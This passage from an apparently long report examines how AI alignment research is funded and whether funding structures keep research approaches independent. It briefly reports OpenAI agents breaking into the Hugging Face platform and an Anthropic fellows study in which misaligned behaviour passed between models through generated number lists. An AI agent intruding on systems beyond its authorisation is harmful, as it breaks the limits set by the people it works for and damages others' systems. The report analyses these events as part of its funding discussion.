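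Wang tested this reasoning on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a major machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. He imagined the conference accepting 10% more papers each year and compared ways of choosing the extra ones. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers chosen at random.

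This is evidence against the golden ticket, but nobody in the study held one. A reviewer with a single ticket might save it for a proposal they understood especially well, whereas Wang had to infer enthusiasm from scores. He could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers. More importantly, citations partly measure popularity. A paper that rejects the field's usual assumptions may have few readers who can build on it, so a rule that finds independent approaches could score poorly on this test.

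Lotteries are another remedy. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), several funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, have drawn at random from all proposals that pass a quality threshold. One drawback is that a proposal can lose to a clearly worse one that also passed.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of partial randomisation in 2022. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation...*, found that applications rose, especially from Asian and British Asian researchers. By January 2025 the winners worked at 112 institutions and included more than 40 independent researchers, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended*. People who had expected a panel to reject them may have decided to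 apply. However, other things may have changed at the same time, and Emond works for the Academy.

A lottery also makes it easier to test whether grants work, because winners and losers differ only by chance. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) used New Zealand's grant lottery to compare 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. A trial that small can detect only large effects, but alignment funders could run similar trials.

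Funding lotteries have two weaknesses as a way to keep approaches independent. Reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw, so an approach they all consider unserious cannot win. The winners will also resemble the entrants, so if nine-tenths of the eligible proposals rest on one assumption, about nine-tenths of the winners will too.

### What Santa Fe's patrons paid for

The Santa Fe Institute avoided specialist reviewers by finding funders who didn't care what economists thought of its economics research. Citicorp gave about $250,000 a year, which let Arthur hire by his own judgment and gave a computer scientist and an economist time to work together before either had results an economics journal would want. The bank wanted better explanations of financial crises but didn't specify a method.

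The money didn't make the approach permanent. Four years was long enough to start an approach but too short to train a generation of researchers in it. The institute had no tenured posts, so its researchers still needed careers in ordinary departments, where they would again face ordinary standards. A new program leader could also change the approach, as Blume and Durlauf did. A few permanent jobs and some doctoral students might have preserved Arthur's approach, but they would have left less room for the people who came later.

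### The structures that alignment has

Alignment depends on one large donor, but it also has other kinds of funding. The table applies the four questions to eight kinds of funding, including two organizations not mentioned earlier in this report: Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that started in June 2026, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies.

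| Structure | Who decides | How many decide separately | How long the money lasts | Where a rejected researcher can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff | Dozens of people with shared priorities | Varies, with renewals | Much smaller donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, guided by recommenders | Twelve recommenders in 2025 | One-off grants in yearly rounds | Another recommender, or the next round |
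| Lightcone Commons | Each donor, guided by evaluators | As many as take part | One-off grants in quarterly rounds | Another evaluator, or the next round |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors | Each regrantor | One-off, mostly small grants | Another regrantor |
| The UK's Alignment Project | A government-led review | One process | One project | Other funders |
| Resolution | Its leaders | One organization | Until its grant runs out | Other employers |
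| Anthropic's fellowship | The company's researchers | Each mentor, within company priorities | Four months | Other fellowships |
| Foresight's hubs | Staff and technical advisers | One process | One-off grants | Lightcone Commons, if the applicant agrees |

### One large funder

Coefficient Giving's most open route for technical researchers was a call for proposals, the *TAIS RFP* (2025). In it, Coefficient Giving described 21 research areas, starred its favorites and warned that it would set a high bar for some of the others. The broad list saved applicants from guessing, but it also showed them, before they started writing, which problems the field's largest donor thought worth solving.

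Coefficient Giving has since moved toward choosing the projects itself. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff member lukeprog (2026) explains that his colleagues increasingly look for a gap in the field, recruit a founder and help that person start an organization. They closed one of their calls for proposals to make time for this. The new approach could produce more variety than a call, since nobody has to wait for the right application. But it can fill only the gaps that staff notice, and people who think the staff have misunderstood the problem now have one fewer way to tell them.

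Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, at least five times what Manifund gave out in 2025. Each additional grantmaker could therefore add a good deal of independent judgment if the organization hires people who disagree with its current staff.

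In the comments on that post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving needed so many more staff when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gets by with temporary judges, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two. lukeprog answered that recruiting founders takes far longer than responding to applications. He added that good organizations can still be short of money because some fall below the funder's standard for value and staff haven't had time to consider others. Applicants may find it hard to tell which reason applies to them.

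A dominant funder can still support a new approach. Redwood Research worked on interpretability and on training models against adversarial examples before it developed AI control, which starts from the assumption that alignment has already failed. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started, continued to fund it through the change, and gave it another $36 million in November 2025. This is a little like HHMI's method of backing people and letting them abandon disappointing projects. A single donor's patience may matter more to a particular group than the number of other donors.

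### Several judges for the same money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several recommenders judge applicants, but the money comes from one fortune, Tallinn's. Each recommender estimates how valuable each additional dollar would be to an applicant. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a small group running, while the next $500,000 might only pay for a nicer office. Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, according to how far he wants to follow their advice. Software then calculates how much each applicant should get, and Tallinn can make final changes.

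In 2025 this gave a few people a lot of influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the three recommenders on its freedom panel to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million. They averaged about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each of the six people on the main panel. As with the Prague group, these three recommended nearly all the money for PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment. They recommended slightly over $1 million, and the main panel recommended $12,000. A panel may recommend little for a group it likes if another panel has already funded most of what the group needs.

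About 98% of the PIBBSS money also depended on matching donations. The fund uses matching partly to encourage grantees to find other donors, but this means an unusual group has to persuade those donors as well as the enthusiasts who recommended it.

The fund has helped agent foundations research continue. In its 2025 round, it recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth and $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network. These sums are small compared with what frontier labs spend, but theorists need little equipment. Every approach the fund supported had already been developed elsewhere.

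Lightcone Commons adds more donors. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, launched it in 2026. Its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, explains that donors and evaluators each rank what they would fund, and people who want the same grant split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor with $9 million wants to give a project $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it $150,000. They pay $90,000 and $10,000 of the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. A project needs only one supporter to get funding, because nobody can veto anyone else's grant.

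The platform planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with results due in October 2026. It is too new to have produced a research approach. Parts of its design could make evaluators more alike. It encourages them to debate applications and read one another's assessments, which is helpful for sharing evidence but harmful if they mostly share conclusions. They also earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to recommend projects donors will like.

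Some of the judges overlap as well. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz says he has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times and will also evaluate applications for the new platform. An applicant he disliked in one process might therefore be judged by him again in the other.

Regranting goes further by giving each judge a separate budget. Manifund's regrantors can fund a project without asking a committee, often within days. In 2023, they provided some of the first money for Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. This is perhaps the clearest case of regranting helping a new approach, though the mathematics behind the approach was much older, and larger donors later supported it too.

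Regrantors don't have to be open-minded for regranting to support varied approaches. One grantmaker's essay, *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, describes a narrow focus on projects that might delay or prevent unaligned superintelligence, including technical work ambitious enough to apply to such a system. Twenty regrantors with criteria that narrow could support a very mixed field if their criteria differed, but not if they had all learned them from the same essays.

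A donor can also do a poor job of separating the judging from the money. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, makes grants out of $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it has considered only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it lacks the staff to evaluate applications. This adds judges, but it excludes anyone whom no established expert will nominate.

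### Government programs

Governments have money that doesn't come from the field's usual donors, and they can reach people those donors don't know. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI, the fund shortlisted 101 and chose its first 60 grantees. Many applicants probably had no connection to Berkeley or effective altruism.

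One process turned down more than nine-tenths of the applicants, so the judging is more concentrated than the applicants are. The money isn't purely public either, since OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier labs. The gift may well do that, but it also makes a frontier lab a partial funder of the public alternative. The grants are too recent to have produced a new approach.

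Britain's other program, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, is funded by ARIA, which gives individual program directors a budget and lets them build a portfolio around an idea. The program began with David Dalrymple's proposal that a powerful AI should come with a mathematical proof that, according to a detailed model of the world, its actions will stay within agreed limits. Few alignment researchers were working on this, and many doubted that anyone could model the world well enough, so a committee could easily have rejected the proposal.

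ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy technology, has a similar structure and has shown that this needn't be reckless. Wang describes research which found that its program directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and that the resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. But each program still depends on one director's judgment. If Dalrymple's idea turns out to be unworkable, much of the portfolio could fail with it, so ARIA gets variety mainly by having several directors with different beliefs.

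### A large grant to one institute

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The decision took six weeks. The grant is more than four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and 1,600 times Foresight's largest ordinary grant.

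A big institute can support work that 1,600 small grants can't. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, as in Kitcher's model, and alignment theory may be one of these. Resolution wants to use AI systems to help produce that theory, which requires expensive computing as well as mathematicians. It also plans several related lines of research, with people in constant contact. If theory declined partly because it had nowhere to train newcomers, the institute could provide that place.

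Those lines are less certain to be independent, because they will share a funder, managers and probably many of the same AI tools, and Resolution's leaders will decide which of them grow. Coefficient Giving is the only donor at first, although Resolution hopes to find others once it has results. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outsiders, and would learn more from that money if it gave some to people who think its whole program is mistaken.

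### Fellowships and programs for new agendas

Frontier labs mostly use fellowships to teach their own approaches. Anthropic pays fellows for four months, gives them about $15,000 a month for computing and has its researchers pitch projects to them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. Fellows help shape their projects, but the questions have to fit Anthropic's priorities. Like Chicago's workshops, the program both trains and recruits researchers, though it is much shorter.

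Anthropic's fellows program has still produced surprising results, including a project on "subliminal learning". A model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior also spread this way, even after careful filtering, but only between models with the same base. This revealed a new problem for people who train one model on another's output. The fellows used Anthropic's existing experimental methods, so the project is better evidence that the program finds new questions than that it starts new approaches.

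Other programs try to start approaches on purpose. Refine, which Adam Shimi ran at the London startup Conjecture in 2022, paid its only cohort, a handful of people, for three months to develop their own research directions instead of joining existing ones. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal, a small group that works on agent foundations. That helped an existing minority approach, but three months is very little time to invent a new one, and anyone who succeeded would have needed a new funder straight away.

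PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has probably done better by importing ideas than Refine did by asking for new ones. The people it supported included Adam Shai, who has a background in neuroscience. He worked with the physicist Paul Riechers on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield had developed partly at the Santa Fe Institute. The theory describes how an ideal predictor updates its beliefs about the hidden process behind its data. Shai, Riechers and their colleagues looked inside a small language model and found the geometric pattern that the theory predicts. Shai and Riechers then founded an organization called Simplex to continue the work.

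Simplex now has its own theory, methods and standard of evidence, so it counts as a distinct approach. PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit, because a program by Habryka's team funded the work first and Riechers already knew the theory. PIBBSS added time and contact with people who understood the alignment problem. PIBBSS has also supported a project on Manifund that would fund unique approaches and have experienced researchers scout for novel ideas. These scouts might spot promising people whom ordinary grantmakers can't assess, but they will still look mainly in the sciences they know.

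### Hubs outside the usual places

The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers researchers money, computing and desks at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Grants usually range from $30,000 to $100,000, and the institute strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person. The program's topics include computers that communities own and control, and insurance against harm from AI, neither of which is a standard alignment agenda.

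The Paris laboratories suggest that a shared building can introduce people from different fields, so an in-person hub is reasonable to try. But Foresight also scores applicants on whether they can make progress before human-level AI arrives, and prefers milestones within one to three years. Everyone who gets a desk in Berlin has therefore been selected using criteria that assume time is short, an assumption many people in Berkeley share. Opening a hub in a second city doesn't add independence if applicants are selected on the same assumption. It's also hard to name an approach to alignment that began at either hub.

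### Donors who own AI shares

The largest threat to all these structures may be that their money rises and falls together. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI.

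Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets if they listed their shares. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually, but only part of it would go to AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in September 2026 that he had basically no idea how much would reach his own organization.

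TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies could shrink just as the companies come under pressure to cut corners. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Redwood depends on philanthropy, and the next wave of philanthropy may depend on the value of the companies that such groups examine.

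A field with several funders can still lose much of its income at once if their wealth depends on the same assets. Suppose four donors each provide a quarter of a field's money, so the effective number of funders is 4. Three of them hold only AI shares, and all four give away a fixed percentage of their wealth every year. If AI shares fall by half, the field immediately loses 37.5% of its income. Small groups on one-off grants would probably suffer first, and many of the unusual approaches are in small groups.

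Both listings were still plans when Berger spoke. A nonprofit that hired then in expectation of the new money was betting that the companies would list and that investors would still value them highly when donors could sell. If AI shares lost a quarter of their value before then, pledges made as a percentage of the founders' wealth would shrink by about as much.

In 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised large sums to AI safety, and some people left their jobs to start projects. The company collapsed that November and the money disappeared. FTX's collapse involved fraud, which nobody is alleging of the AI companies, but grantees are just as exposed if a donor loses their wealth without fraud.

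Owning AI shares could also bias what donors support, though it's too early to say how much. People whose wealth depends on Anthropic may prefer technical research to campaigns against building superintelligence. But Tallinn is a major donor to MIRI, which wants governments to stop frontier development. Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding MIRI, but MIRI reported in 2026 that he had given it $10 million. Donors' holdings don't determine their grants, but the possible bias is a reason to keep some funders whose money comes from elsewhere. Governments are the obvious candidates because their budgets depend on the whole economy. Donors who hold AI shares could sell some early and set aside several years of grants, which would protect their grantees and let them work as patiently as HHMI's scientists did.

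### Whether paying for variety means paying for weak work

Most unusual proposals are bad, and many are unusual because better researchers have already considered the idea and dropped it. Wang's results partly support this objection, since choosing papers by average score worked better than trusting a single enthusiast. A field that deliberately funds what most experts dislike should expect to waste more of its money. It will also use up the time of mentors and reviewers, who may be scarcer than money.

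A small program can leave the average citation ranking only slightly lower. In Wang's test, the enthusiasts' choices took up 10 of every 110 places and ranked 7.75 points lower in citations than the papers the panel would have picked, which lowers the average for all 110 by about 0.7 points. In exchange, the field gets some projects that don't depend on the panel's judgment. If most work rests on one assumption that may well be false, an independent project with a small chance of success can do more for the field than another good project of the usual kind.

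That reply works only if the project is independent. Ten eccentric theories of AI may look different and still all assume that future systems will resemble today's chatbots. If funders reward novelty, applicants will learn to advertise it, just as they learned to advertise usefulness. A funder could instead ask which widely shared assumption a proposal does not rely on, and have an expert in the subject check the answer.

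The reply also depends on funders being able to recognize success. HHMI could wait and see which papers other scientists used. In alignment, nobody can yet test whether a method will control a system far more capable than today's, so a funder might support a good independent idea for years and then drop it because it looked no better than the bad ones.

Funders can limit the waste by paying in stages. For example, they could give twenty unusual projects $100,000 each and then offer the best four several years of support. The second decision would be easier because the funder could judge work the researchers had already done. But if the same panel that disliked the proposals also chose the four, it would probably keep the most conventional ones. The funder would need to give that decision to different people, including at least one who doubts the assumptions behind its other grants.
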